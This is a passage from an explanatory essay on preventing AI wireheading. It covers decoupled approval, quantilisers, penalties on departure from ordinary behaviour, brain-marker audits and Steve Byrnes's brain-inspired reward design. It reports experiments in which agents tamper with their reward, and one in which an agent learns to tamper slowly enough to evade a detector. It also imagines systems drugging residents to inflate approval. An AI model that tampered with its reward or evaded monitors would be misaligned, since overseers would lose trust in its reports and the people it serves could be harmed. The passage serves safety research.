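Suppose a supervisor would give 5 for honest work and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 100 to whatever feedback arrives. In ordinary training, work scores 5 and tampering scores 100. If the system instead uses the new method and chooses each action half the time, questions about work receive 5 + (0.5 × 100) = 55 on average, and questions about tampering receive 0 + (0.5 × 100) = 50. Work scores 5 points higher, just as it would with honest feedback.

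The researchers tested this in a simulated three-dimensional world where an agent collects apples and can move two blocks. The distance between the blocks determines the feedback the agent receives. The table shows how the agents behaved after training. Where it gives two figures, each comes from a different learning algorithm.

| Feedback used in training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
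|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18%, 26% | 13.4, 9.5 |
| Approval of a separate action | 6%, 12% | 13.7, 11.9 |
| Reward that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

An agent with nothing to gain from moving the blocks still disturbed them in 6% of episodes, so the better decoupled agent tampered no more often than we would expect by accident. This is the strongest experimental result for any of these designs. But most of the figures average only two training runs, and the approval came from a trained network that estimated the value of each action well. If human supervisors gave the approval instead, they would have to foresee the long-term effects of actions that nobody took.

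A designer could combine this method with a decoder by reading residents' reactions as they hear about a proposed policy. If the system drugged residents so that every proposal sounded wonderful, all the proposals would gain equally, so the drug wouldn't affect what the system learned. An addictive drug would affect it, because addicted residents would especially favor proposals to supply more of the drug. Uesato and colleagues call actions that raise their own approval "self-aggrandizing", and their proof does not cover them. The method needs no theory of well-being, but the system will learn any mistakes its supervisors make about well-being.

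### Optimising less

The argument that optimisation leads to wireheading assumes that a system picks the action with the highest score. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a design called a quantiliser, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents as a safer alternative for limited tasks. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies AI safety.) It works like this:

1. Start with the actions that people ordinarily take, in proportion to how often they take them.
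2. Rank these actions by their predicted score.
3. Keep the top 1%.
4. Choose one of those at random.

Suppose that one ordinary action in a million is disastrous. The top 1% of a million actions contains 10,000 actions, so even if the disastrous one is among them, the chance of choosing it is one in 10,000. Sampling from the top share q multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q, so sampling from the top 1% makes any danger at most 100 times as likely, even if the designers have never thought of it.

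If city planners almost never put electrodes in residents' brains, a quantiliser that starts from their behaviour will almost never do so either. The guarantee is much weaker for harms that are already common. If one in 200 ordinary actions involves giving out an addictive painkiller, choosing from the top 1% of actions could raise the chance to one in two. Small risks also add up over many decisions. If each decision has an independent one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 10,000 decisions is 63%. And if the system chooses each step of a three-step plan separately from the top 1%, the whole plan could become 100³, or a million, times more likely than usual.

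One practical version of a quantiliser ranks recordings of people doing a task and copies one of the best. It is less clear how to build one for running a city, and a comment in Forethought's newsletter describes training one as an open problem. Nobody seems to have tried a quantiliser on a measure of well-being.

Designers can also let the system choose freely but subtract a penalty that grows as it departs from ordinary behaviour. Developers often do this when they train language models on human ratings, to keep the trained model close to the original. One measure of departure is

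D = average of (p/p₀ − 1)²

where p₀ is the ordinary probability of an action, p is its new probability, and the average is over ordinary behaviour. For a quantiliser, D is 1/q − 1, which comes to 3 for the top quarter and 99 for the top 1%.

This measure is useful because it limits how badly a correlated proxy can fail. Suppose that scores and true well-being have a correlation of r across ordinary actions. If we measure both in standard deviations,

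gain in well-being ≥ r × gain in score − √((1 − r²) × D)

The last term allows for the part of well-being that the score misses. That part has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), and a departure of D can move its average by at most √D of those standard deviations.

If scores follow a bell curve and r is 0.9, choosing from the top quarter raises the score by 1.27 and well-being by at least 0.39. Choosing from the top 1% raises the score by 2.67, but well-being could fall by as much as 1.94. So even with a very good proxy, only mild optimisation is sure to help. If r is 0.3, about what the relief decoder achieved on single trials, the formula does not guarantee any improvement, even when choosing from the top quarter.

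A penalty doesn't require a complete theory of well-being, but someone must have measured well-being in another way to know r. The penalty also discourages good departures from habit. If a city has always neglected its lonely residents, the penalty counts against visiting them.

*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* goes further and looks for systems that have no utility function to maximise. For example, a system could aim to keep the average reading between 6 and 7, so it would have no reason to push anyone to 30, where a decoder might be completely wrong. But it could still reach 6.5 with a mild drug if that was the easiest way.

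### Keeping the marker for audits

If optimising a measure spoils it, designers could train the system on something else and use the brain marker only to check the results. The city's system might learn from surveys and planners' approval. Researchers would scan some residents before and after a new policy. If the survey scores had risen and the brain readings had not, they would investigate.

An experiment by Uesato and colleagues shows why the marker should stay out of training. They built a tampering detector and tested it on an agent that had never trained against it. The detector caught every episode in which that agent tampered. They then trained another agent with a penalty whenever the detector suspected tampering. That agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% of all episodes it tampered without setting off the detector. They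 suggest using a detector to decide whether to release a system. They warn that this could also fail if the system learns to evade a detector during training and its designers think the tampering has stopped.

Even an audit becomes a target if designers keep adjusting the system until it passes. Suppose a bad system has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a company tests 20 bad versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An auditor could limit the number of attempts or use a new marker each time.

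Nobody appears to have tested this proposal with a brain marker. It should work best against policies that raise people's reports without changing their feelings. A drug that gave real pleasure would raise both the survey scores and the brain readings, so the audit would not detect a problem. Whether there was a problem would depend on which account of well-being one accepts.

### Copying the brain's own safeguards

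People's brains also learn from reward, yet most of us don't spend our lives trying to maximize it. Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, hopes to learn from this. In *Reward function design*, he points to people who refuse addictive drugs they would find rewarding. Some alcoholics go further and change the reward to fit their values by taking disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant.

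An article in Asterisk explains Byrnes's theory, which divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, and a steering subsystem, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering subsystem is mostly fixed from birth and sends the signals that train the learning subsystem. It has no concept of a respected colleague, so it can't directly make us ashamed of a mistake in front of one. Byrnes proposes that circuits he calls thought assessors learn to predict the steering subsystem's reactions from what we are thinking, and so connect inborn reactions to ideas we acquire later.

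This lets a reward depend on what someone thinks as well as on what they do. Most AI rewards depend only on outward behaviour, so a penalty for lying only punishes lies that are detected. Human compassion also depends on thoughts, since the thought of a friend's suffering is unpleasant even when the friend is far away and will never know what we did. Byrnes suggests that the brain updates its model of other people mainly when they are physically present. At other times the model stays active but stops learning, so we don't gradually learn that we can hurt absent friends without consequences.

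A designer might use this approach for a brain-based target. The system would learn what happy residents are like from headset readings taken during ordinary life, while engineers were sure that the headsets worked. The designer would then freeze what it had learned and reward the system when its model of the world contained residents like that. Falsified readings could no longer change what it had learned. But the system would still have to classify a person with an electrode as happy or not, and its training would not determine which.

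Byrnes has no solution to this problem. If a system keeps updating its motivations to fit the reward, it will eventually exploit errors in the reward, and he treats wireheading as a special case of such exploitation. If the updates stop, what the system wants will depend on the order of its experiences and on how it extends its concepts to new cases. He thinks stopping all updates at a fixed time is too crude. Corrections can also come too late, because a system that plans to edit its own reward may succeed before any penalty arrives.

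Researchers sometimes distinguish an easy problem of wireheading from a hard one. In the easy problem, a system alters its own reward formula. This can be solved by having the system judge plans by its current formula. In the hard problem, the system influences the people whose feedback teaches it the formula. Byrnes gives the hard problem as one reason to doubt that a system could become safe by inferring what people want from their behaviour. Another is that nobody knows how to find the part of a learned world model that represents a person or what that person wants.

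No one has yet built a reward on this pattern and shown that it prevents wireheading. Some neuroscience fits the theory. For example, the regions of the mouse brain that Byrnes assigns to steering contain an unusually large share of its distinct cell types, though *Asterisk* describes the theory as far from validated in its details. The approach might reduce the need for a theory of well-being, because a system that cared about people might work out what was good for them much as a friend does. But someone would first have to write the reward as code, and Byrnes doesn't know what that code should be.

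Even a faithful copy of the brain's safeguards would have limits, since they did not protect the woman who compulsively stimulated her own thalamus.
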